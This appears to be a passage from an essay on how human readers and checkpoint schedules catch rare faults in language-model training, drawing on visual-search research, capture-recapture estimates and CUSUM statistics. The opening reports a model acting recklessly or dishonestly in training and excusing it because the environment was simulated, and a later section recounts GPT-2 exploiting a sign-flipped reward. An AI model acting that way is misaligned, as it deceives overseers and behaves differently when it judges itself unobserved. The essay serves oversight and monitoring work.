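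Milder signs had also appeared in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was simulated. Someone reading random episodes would need to read about 12,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Most of these episodes came from certain tasks on simulated websites and desktops, where the rate early in training was 0.65%, so reading 460 early episodes of those tasks would have given the same chance. A reader might still have ignored the behavior, because the model was right that the websites and applications in training were simulated.

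## Experiments on how often people overlook rare targets

The calculations so far use the same recognition rate, s, for a human reader however rare the failure is. Experiments in which people search pictures for hidden objects suggest that this rate is too high for rare failures, because people miss a larger share of an object's appearances when the object is rarer. If reading works the same way, a rare failure is harder to find both because few outputs contain it and because readers overlook it in a larger share of those outputs.

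### From volunteers to radiologists

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30%, although they could look at each picture for as long as they wanted.

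Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a smaller effect. Ten of their 20 participants did much the same task as Wolfe's and missed 10% of tools when half the pictures had one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in 50 did. The other ten could press a key to take back their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't matter when people can correct themselves. That seems too strong because, although the rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, ten people are too few to rule out a real rise of that size.

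Trained professionals miss rare targets too. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancer cases from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible enough to detect.

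The setting changed along with the frequency, so the effect of frequency is harder to isolate, though one would expect radiologists to take more care with patients who seemed real. The sample is also small, with 15 misses in 50, so the true miss rate in the clinic could be from about 18% to 45%.

### Why people miss rare targets

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before saying yes (a stricter criterion), but their ability to tell targets from other things (sensitivity) barely changed. The size of the shift in criterion is uncertain because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

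People may also stop looking too early. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, answers just before a miss came about a quarter of a second faster than those before a successful find. But haste can't fully explain the misses, because an experiment that penalised very fast answers still produced high miss rates. Some misses happen when a person who has said "no" hundreds of times says it again just as they notice the target. The correction key let people fix these. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose that mind wandering causes most of the misses.

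A reader may even have a sound reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who checks drafts and wants to lose as little time as possible. If a draft contains an error, the chance of not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Let p be the share of drafts with an error, and D the extra minutes lost later if an error gets through. Checking is worth continuing until

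p × D × e^(−V/κ) / κ = 1,

at which point the reader still misses a share κ/(pD) of the errors. With κ = 5 and D = 590, that is 8.5% of errors when one draft in ten has one, and 85% when one in 100 does. Below a rate of 0.85%, checking isn't worth starting.

The answer should be very different for an inspector, because recognising one failure can reveal a fault in thousands of other outputs, which makes D very large. But an inspector who judges each output on its own may well behave like Lijo's reader.

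### What has reduced the effect

Most attempts to make people miss fewer rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they had not looked at. Having two people search has given mixed results.

Making targets temporarily common works better. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners searched five sets of bags, with many more weapons in the fourth. They found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier study tested seven remedies, and only bursts of common targets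 with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues instead scattered extra targets through the task and told participants about each one after they had answered. In one experiment, this raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. But when participants had to look for both Ts and Os and all the extra targets were Ts, they found more Ts but did not find more Os.

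Another approach is to have people pick the item most like the target in every picture, whether or not a target is there. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, the low-prevalence effect was much smaller when participants did this. Someone must then decide whether each chosen item is a real target, and Becker and colleagues cite a later experiment in which the effect returned at that step. Someone checking model outputs could still use this method by marking the most suspicious sentence in every output and giving the marked sentences to a second reader.

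### From pictures to model outputs

Fleck and Mitroff's participants spent under three seconds on each picture and knew what they were looking for. Someone inspecting a model's outputs often doesn't know what the fault looks like, but may spend two minutes on each output and can go back to it, so slips of response should be rare. Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists to avoid the effect for a similar reason, because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and cited a 2003 laboratory study that found no significant effect in radiology. The later results from the breast clinic suggest that working slowly is not enough to prevent the effect.

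Inspectors also rarely learn whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people got this feedback after each picture. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even counted more things as members of a category as it became rarer. An inspector who rarely sees a real fault might likewise start to flag harmless oddities.

A limited search found no study that varied the error rate in language-model text or code and counted how many errors people missed. The closest is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, in which people checked boxes that a simulated program had drawn around letters. The more accurate the program was, the more often they accepted a box around the wrong letter. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, reports that people who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors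 in code labelled as written by a language model, and adjusted what they looked for.

Studies of medical text show that s can be low even when errors are common. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, two junior doctors proofread 100 reports containing 64 errors and caught only 39% and 28% of the left-right mix-ups. But *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The kind of error probably matters at least as much as its frequency.

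### The effect on sample size

In the 2005 experiment, people recognized 70% of targets when they appeared one time in 100. At that recognition rate, someone must read 427 outputs to be 95% confident of detecting a failure that occurs in 1% of outputs, instead of the 299 needed if they recognize every failure. If the recognition rate s falls as the failure rate p falls, the required sample grows faster than in proportion to 1/p.

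In the 2005 results, s fell by about 13.5 percentage points for each tenfold drop in frequency. The last column of the table extends that trend to rarer failures. This extension is a guess, because few experiments have tested frequencies below 1%.

| Failure rate | Perfect reader | s stays at 70% | s keeps falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 427 (s = 70%) |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 5,349 (s = 56%) |
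| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,795 | 69,667 (s = 43%) |

Detection rates may fall much more steeply as targets become rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. If s were 92% for a 1% failure and 27% for a 0.1% failure, the required sample would rise 34-fold, from 325 outputs to 11,094.

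The game may be the closer comparison for someone reading model outputs. Its players often had something to report, as a reader often finds ordinary mistakes, yet they still missed the particular items that hardly ever appeared. They had also had less practice with those items, but the same is true of a reader facing a new fault.

### Planting known failures

A company can use known failures to test human readers as well as monitors, if it mixes them into real outputs without telling the readers which they are. If a reader flags 35 of 50 planted failures, the estimate of s is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%. Across that interval, the sample needed to detect a failure that occurs in 1% of outputs ranges from 364 to 544.

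Planting failures also makes them more common, which can raise the detection rate being measured. If the 50 are mixed with 427 real outputs, more than one output in ten is faulty, and the reader will probably be more alert than usual. Keeping planted failures at 1% would require 4,950 real outputs, and reading all 5,000 would take 167 hours. Evans and colleagues dealt with this by spreading their cases over nine months, and suggested that hospitals could use planted cases for regular audits.

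Planting failures all the time also avoids the problem, because readers are then measured under the same conditions as their real work. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. It may not be the best use of readers' time, though, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases does not improve sensitivity over double screening.

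As with monitors, the choice of known failures matters. Companies will tend to plant visible mistakes, such as a wrong number, but *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no system found were all omissions. The planted failures should therefore include answers with a missing warning or step.

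### Comparing two readers

Two people can also read the same outputs separately and use the overlap between the failures they find to estimate the total number of failures. Ecologists use the same calculation, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose Ana finds 20 failures in a sample, Ben finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. Ben found ten of Ana's 20, so his recognition rate is about 50%. Ana found ten of Ben's 15, so hers is about 67%. If Ana's 20 are 67% of all the failures, there are 30 in total. In general,

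total failures ≈ (Ana's finds × Ben's finds) / finds in common.

Together the two readers found 25 different failures, which leaves about five that neither noticed, though this estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The method also needs some failures to appear on both lists, so it can't measure how well readers checked a sample in which they found none. To measure that, the company needs planted failures or an estimate from earlier work.

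The formula assumes that Ben is as likely to recognise a failure that Ana missed as one that she found. Suppose the sample contains 60 failures, and 30 of them are omissions that neither reader notices. The two lists would be the same, so the formula would still estimate 30 failures. But Ana's true recognition rate would be 33%, not 67%, and Ben's would be 25%, not 50%.

To see the bias in general, let u and v be Ana's and Ben's chances of recognising a particular failure, which vary from one failure to another, and write E for the average over all N failures. Ana finds about N × E[u] failures, Ben finds N × E[v], and they have N × E[uv] in common. The formula therefore gives about

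N × E[u]E[v] / (E[u]E[v] + Cov(u, v)),

where Cov(u, v), the covariance, is positive if the failures that are hard for Ana also tend to be hard for Ben. In that case the estimate of the total is too low and both recognition rates look too high. If the readers specialise, for example in arithmetic and in tone, the covariance can be negative and the errors go the other way.

Some misses depend on the target. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. In some displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were random. Two people's misses may overlap less than those of one person searching twice, but colleagues who learned from the same guidelines could easily miss the same kinds of target.

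The company can measure this bias with planted failures. If both readers check a set containing 60 of them and the formula gives an estimate of 30 from their lists, that is half the true number, and the company should expect a similar shortfall for real failures of the same kinds.

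## How the spacing of checkpoints affects the delay before a bug is found

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue short passages in a style that people rated highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that a code change reversed the sign of the reward during one run, so the model was rewarded most for the text people liked least. Such a mistake would usually produce gibberish, but the model kept writing fluently because the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from ordinary language. The people rating its text had instructions to give sexually explicit passages a very low score, and the model soon wrote only such passages, even when the opening was innocent.

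Any one of those outputs would have revealed the bug, but the researchers were asleep and noticed only once training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any rater halt the run, as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord, could have prevented the problem. This implies that some raters may have seen the explicit text before the researchers did. Detection delay, the time from a fault's start to its first recognition, is of little use as a measure if the person who recognises the fault can't stop the run.

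A run of this type had two million episodes. Reading one output from every 20,000 episodes would have meant reading 100 outputs, which would have taken a little over three hours. The reader would have found the explicit text an average of 10,000 episodes after it had taken over, or 0.5% of the run.

### A restart after a trillion tokens

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, lost two days of training to a fault that people reading the model's outputs would probably have missed. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is the team's account of training SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 384 H100 processors. For two days the logs looked normal. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was falling, and benchmark scores were rising. At about one trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, the team compared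 those scores with the scores of an older model, SmolLM2, at the same stage. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it had nearly twice as many parameters and better data.

The team had tested almost every other difference between the two models, so it suspected the code that splits a model's weights between processors. It trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version was consistently worse. Each processor should have used a different random seed to set its share of the starting weights, but they all used the same one. The team found and fixed this within a day of noticing the gap. It then restarted from the beginning, because the bug had affected every checkpoint since the first step.

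Evaluations of checkpoints exposed this bug. A person reading the outputs would have seen the mistakes expected of a small, half-trained model. The fault was a shift that could be recognised only against a baseline, and the team had one only because it had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints. Without them, the team might have finished training and got a model about as good as SmolLM2 for almost twice the cost.

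The same team later met the reverse case while teaching SmolLM3 to chat. The benchmark scores looked fine, but the model ignored requests to play a character such as a pirate, because a bug had removed the system message from every training example. Fixing the bug made no difference to the scores, so someone had to try the model to find it.

Reading outputs can also reveal faults much earlier, in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. *No Second Run* (2026) describes AI agents that read pilot models' replies to greetings and common questions. When asked to recommend a dinner, one model instead wrote a multiple-choice question, "Does this sentence make sense?", and answered it. The agents traced this pattern to poorly filtered synthetic questions in the training data. They traced two other odd patterns, including what looked like a leaked password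 for a software service, to separate defects in the data.

Neither method replaces checks on the training code. *Plumbline* (2026) examines faults in such code, including 32 silent ones. Of these, 29 were first found by comparing each part of the training process with a reference version, and only one by watching for runs that stopped, stalled or became unstable.

### The expected delay

Many faults begin partway through a run, for example when someone changes the code or the data. If an inspector reads outputs from a checkpoint every T days, and a fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two readings, the next reading comes an average of T/2 days after the fault begins.

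Let d be the detection probability at each checkpoint, which comes from the basic formula. The average number of checkpoints the inspector needs, m, follows from a short argument. The inspector always uses one checkpoint, and with probability 1 − d is then back at the start, so

m = 1 + (1 − d)m,

which gives m = 1/d. The first of these checkpoints comes after T/2 on average, and the other 1/d − 1 follow at intervals of T. Therefore

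mean delay = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T/d − T/2.

If a fault appears in every output and any reader would recognise it, d is 1 and the mean delay is T/2. That is half a day with daily reading and three and a half days with weekly reading. Reading one output per checkpoint is enough to find the fault, so only a shorter interval reduces the delay.

### The same amount of reading, daily or weekly

An inspector with a fixed amount of time can read a few outputs often or many outputs rarely. At r outputs a day, each session covers rT outputs, and for a failure rate p the detection probability is close to 1 − e^(−prT). The product prT is the number of affected outputs that the inspector can expect in one session. When it is small,

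1/d ≈ 1/(prT) + 1/2.

Multiplying by T and subtracting T/2 leaves

mean delay ≈ 1/(pr).

For a rare fault, the delay before it is found does not depend on the interval between checkpoints. A weekly reader starts later than a daily reader but covers seven times as many outputs in a session, and the two effects cancel. The table gives the exact delays at 50 outputs a day, which take 100 minutes to read.

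| Failure rate | 50 outputs every day | 350 every week | 1,500 every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 days | 3.5 days | 15 days |
| 10% | 0.5 days | 3.5 days | 15 days |
| 1% | 2.0 days | 3.7 days | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 20 days | 20 days | 24 days |
| 0.01% | 200 days | 200 days | 200 days |

The interval matters when a session would normally contain several affected outputs, because a shorter interval would let the inspector find the fault sooner and with less reading. Reading daily is never slower than reading weekly at the same r, so its only disadvantage is the effort of setting up each session.

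These are averages, and the delay for rare faults varies widely. When the average is 20 days, readers find half of all faults within 14 days, but one in 20 takes more than 60 days to find. The 60-day figure is 3/(pr), the rule of three expressed in days. If a reader recognises only half of the affected outputs, the average doubles to 40 days.

If the inspector instead reads a fixed number of outputs from each checkpoint, d stays the same whatever the spacing, and the delay grows in proportion to T. With 50 outputs per checkpoint, a 1% fault takes 2.0 days to find if the checkpoints are a day apart and 14 days if they are a week apart. A 0.1% fault takes 20 and 140 days respectively. A team that moves from weekly to daily sessions on this plan will find faults much sooner. For the 0.1% fault, this is entirely because the team reads seven times as many outputs, though it may credit the closer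 spacing.

Spacing matters again when some readers can't see the fault at all. If half of all readers take it for normal behaviour, and a different, randomly chosen person reads each checkpoint, d can't exceed 50% and the mean delay can't fall below 1.5T, however many outputs each person reads. That is 10.5 days with weekly sessions and 1.5 days with daily ones. If the same person reads every checkpoint, half of these faults stay hidden for the whole run. Rotating readers requires no extra reading and seems well worth doing.

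### Faults that grow

The GPT-2 model wrote no explicit text in its first batch but learned to write it over time, just as OpenAI's later models learned to mention goblins more and more often. When a fault is learned this way, the failure rate starts near zero and rises, so the first few checkpoints after the fault begins produce almost no failures.

Let the rate rise by a per day, so that after t days it is at. An inspector who reads r outputs a day, spread evenly, can expect to have met r × at²/2 affected outputs by then. The chance of having met none is e^(−rat²/2), and the mean delay is the area under this curve:

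mean delay = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rat²/2) dt = √(π/(2ra)).

If the failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day and the inspector reads 50 outputs a day, the mean delay before the bug is found is √(π/0.1), or 5.6 days. By then, about 0.56% of outputs are affected. Reading the same total number of outputs in one session a week raises the mean delay only to about 6.2 days.

The delay falls only with the square root of the amount of reading, because a fault is rarer the earlier an inspector looks for it. Doubling the reading cuts the delay from 5.6 days to 4.0, and halving the delay takes four times as much reading. The delay also rises only with the square root of how slowly a fault grows, so a fault that grows ten times more slowly takes about 18 days to find rather than 56.

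When a fault grows during a run, it is worth reading more outputs from late checkpoints than from early ones. An example is a 20-day run in which a fault begins on the first day and grows at a constant rate until it affects 2% of outputs at the end, and an inspector has time to read 300 outputs.

| How the inspector spends 300 reads | Chance of missing the fault | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 every day | 5% | 10 days |
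| Rising steadily from almost none to 30 a day | 1.8% | 11 days |
| All from the final checkpoint | 0.2% | 20 days |

The rising schedule cuts the misses by almost two-thirds and adds about one day to the delay. Doing all the reading at the end is most likely to find the fault, but it is the least useful option because the run is over by then.

Late checkpoints can also reveal more faults, because a fault that lasts is present in every checkpoint after it begins. A sample from day 18 can reveal lasting faults that began on any of the previous 17 days. The exception is a fault that removes its own evidence. For example, if a grader punishes a model for mentioning something, the model may stop mentioning it, so early episodes are the better ones to read.

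### A running score for shifts

The formulas above don't apply to a shift in the failure rate, because no single output proves one. It is better to accumulate evidence across checkpoints than to compare each one with a baseline separately, because a small rise might fall short of significance at many checkpoints in a row. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for doing this in 1954, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM, and factories have long used it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

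The inspector keeps a running score that starts at zero. For each new output, the inspector divides the output's probability if the shift has happened by its probability if it hasn't, and adds the logarithm of the result to the score. If the score would fall below zero, the inspector sets it to zero. When the score passes a chosen threshold, h, the inspector raises an alarm.

In the goblin example, the share of answers with the word rose from 0.1% to 0.275%. An answer that contains "goblin" adds ln(0.00275/0.001), or 1.01, to the score. An answer without it subtracts only 0.00175, so one goblin cancels out about 577 answers without one. At the old rate goblins turn up once in 1,000 answers, which is too seldom to keep the score up, and it keeps returning to zero. At the new rate they turn up once in 364, and the score climbs by an average of

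0.00275 × 1.0116 − 0.99725 × 0.00175 ≈ 0.00103 per answer.

Without the reset at zero, a long normal period would push the score far below zero, and a new shift would have to raise it all the way back up before anyone noticed the shift.

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. For any h, the average number of outputs between false alarms is at least e^h. An inspector who will accept one false alarm per million outputs can therefore set h to ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and the alarm will come roughly 13.8/0.00103, or 13,400, outputs after the shift. That threshold is higher than necessary, because it puts false alarms about two billion outputs apart. A threshold of about 6.3 gives one false alarm per million outputs and shortens the delay to around 5,500 outputs.

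Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the threshold and about 2,200 outputs to the delay. The method needs a reliable figure for the normal rate, which the two-sample comparison in the goblin case did not need. It works best if the inspector's guess at the size of the shift is roughly right.

A person reading 50 outputs a day would need about nine months to get through 13,400. A program that searches 10,000 outputs from every checkpoint needs only one or two checkpoints, so the delay depends almost entirely on how far apart the checkpoints are.

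The same method works for benchmark scores. Suppose a model's score relative to its predecessor normally has a standard deviation of one point across checkpoints, and a bug lowers the score by one point. An inspector who waits for a single score three points below normal will take 44 checkpoints on average to detect the bug. One who adds up the shortfalls, subtracting half a point each time, and raises the alarm when the total passes five points will take about ten, with slightly fewer false alarms. Scores from neighbouring checkpoints tend to err in the same direction, though, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice than the standard tables suggest.

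A real change in a score can also mislead. In the main run that *No Second Run* describes, the average benchmark score stayed near 61 from 4.1 trillion to 7 trillion tokens, and training seemed to have stalled. But when the team briefly trained each checkpoint further on worked examples before testing it, the average score rose from 65.3 to 66.8 over the same period. An alarm from a running score is a reason to investigate, but restarting a run because of an alarm alone would be a mistake.

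### Saving, sampling and reading

In all these formulas, T is the time between checkpoints whose outputs somebody reads. Teams usually save checkpoints far more often than that, to limit how much training a crash destroys. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup on the training of the 102-billion-parameter model Solar Open, reports that checkpoints in the main phase were 2.2 hours apart. Over 23 crashes and other abnormal stops, the average loss was 0.98 hours of training, close to the 1.1 hours that T/2 predicts if T is instead the time between saves.

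A crash is obvious immediately, so only the work since the last checkpoint is lost. Saving checkpoints more often does not help reveal a silent bug, and all the work done since that bug began is lost.

Before anyone can read a checkpoint's outputs, someone has to load the saved weights on a machine, send prompts and collect the replies. Reinforcement learning is easier because training itself produces outputs, so the GPT-2 team only had to look at them. A full checkpoint also holds data that sampling doesn't need. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that a checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model contains 621 GiB of weights and twice that amount in records used only to resume training. A team that wants more checkpoints to read could save just the weights, which take up a third of the space.

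Sampling can also introduce faults. Teams often convert a checkpoint to another format before running it, and *Plumbline* lists ten problems in which the conversion altered the model, five of them silent. An inspector might then spend days looking for a training bug that doesn't exist. To guard against this, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a small Tamil language model, tested a checkpoint and its converted version on the same text. The two versions gave closely matching scores to possible next tokens and ranked the same token first at every position.

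That team had one program copy the newest checkpoint off the rented training machine about every two hours and another archive a copy every 10,000 steps. The run was checked every hour on the first day and every two hours after that. For the first few days, the copies left out the logs and validation results, which existed only on the rented machine.

A reading schedule for a real training run could follow SmolLM3's public checkpoints. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 Checkpoints* lists 118 of them for the main stages of training, one every 40,000 steps, or 94.4 billion tokens. According to the release announcement, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the run covered 11.2 trillion tokens in 24 days, so these checkpoints are 4.9 hours apart. Reading ten outputs from each would mean reading about 50 a day. A fault in every output would then go unnoticed for 2.4 hours on average, compared with 12 hours with a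 single daily session of 50 outputs. A fault in 0.1% of outputs would still take about 20 days to find, because it appears once in every 1,000 outputs on average.

Other runs have far more checkpoints. The first stage of an Olmo 3 run lasted 1.4 million steps, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from late in that stage that are 1,000 steps apart. If the spacing was the same throughout, the stage had about 1,400 checkpoints. Reading ten outputs from each would take 470 hours, and reading one from each would take 47. If a fault affected every output, one from each would still reveal it at the next checkpoint.

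Even spacing makes sense if faults are equally likely to begin at any time, but they probably aren't. A restart is one likely time for a fault to begin. In one experiment in *Plumbline*, a run that resumed from a checkpoint raised no error, but its loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. *No Second Run* found that its own runs could resume with the training data in a different order. Solar Open's training stopped abnormally about once every 56 hours, so a long run may have many restarts. Reading a few outputs soon after every restart, code change and new data stage avoids most of the T/2 wait for faults that begin at those points.

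### What the delay costs

If a team has to discard all training done since a fault began, a longer delay in finding the fault wastes more money. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost $2.75 million to train, based on about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors at $2 per processor-hour. That is about $49,000 per day.

At that price, and with 50 outputs a day, a fault in every output wastes about $25,000 of training if the inspector reads daily and $172,000 if weekly. A fault in 1% of outputs wastes $100,000 with daily reading and $183,000 with weekly reading, and one in 0.1% of outputs wastes about $1 million on either schedule. Doubling the reading to 100 outputs a day would halve that last loss and add less than two hours of work a day, so a team worried about such rare faults should hire another reader before changing its schedule.

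Training SmolLM3 on the trillion tokens took about 2.1 days. At the same price per hour, this cost roughly $40,000, or 9% of the run, not counting the time spent finding the bug.

For faults that are visible in nearly every output, a team can calculate the best interval. Let K be the cost of one reading session, C the cost of a day's training, and λ the number of such faults that begin per day. The sessions cost K/T a day, and the faults waste λC × T/2. The total is lowest when

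T = √(2K/(λC)).

Engineers use a formula of the same form to decide how often to save checkpoints in case of a crash. If a session costs $100, the run has Olmo 3's daily cost, and one such fault occurs every ten days, the best interval is about five hours. That fault rate is a guess, but the interval grows only with the square root of the time between faults, so it would double if faults were a quarter as frequent.

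Going back also requires the team to have kept a checkpoint from before the fault. The newest one is on average half a saving interval older than the fault, which adds only about an hour of lost training if the team saves every 2.2 hours. Solar Open's storage grew by about 510 TB over 523 saves, or roughly 1 TB each, so keeping every checkpoint from the last 20 days would take about 210 TB. Keeping one a day would take 20 TB, but the team would lose about half a day more training on average whenever it had to go back. Testing that the saved files load is also worthwhile.

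Some runs end before an inspector is likely to find a rare fault. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued reinforcement learning for 21 days. Someone who read 50 outputs a day during that time would have had a 65% chance of finding a 0.1% fault that was there from the start, and a 10% chance of finding a 0.01% fault. Tracking the reward cannot replace reading outputs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failures in reinforcement learning, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A fault that remains when a run ends can also pass into the next model, as Anthropic's grading error did across three models.

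The delay is best measured in days of training when a team has to start again. But when the harm comes from the affected episodes themselves, because each one teaches the model something wrong, the number of affected episodes matters more. The average number that occur before the inspector reads one doesn't depend on how rare the fault is. If training produces N episodes a day and the inspector reads r of them at random, each affected episode has an r/N chance of being read, so the average is N/r. With a million episodes a day and 50 reads, that is 20,000 affected episodes, which takes two days for a fault that affects 1% of episodes and 20 days for one that affects 0.1%. The average is the same for a fault that becomes more common over time, and only more reading or better readers will lower it.
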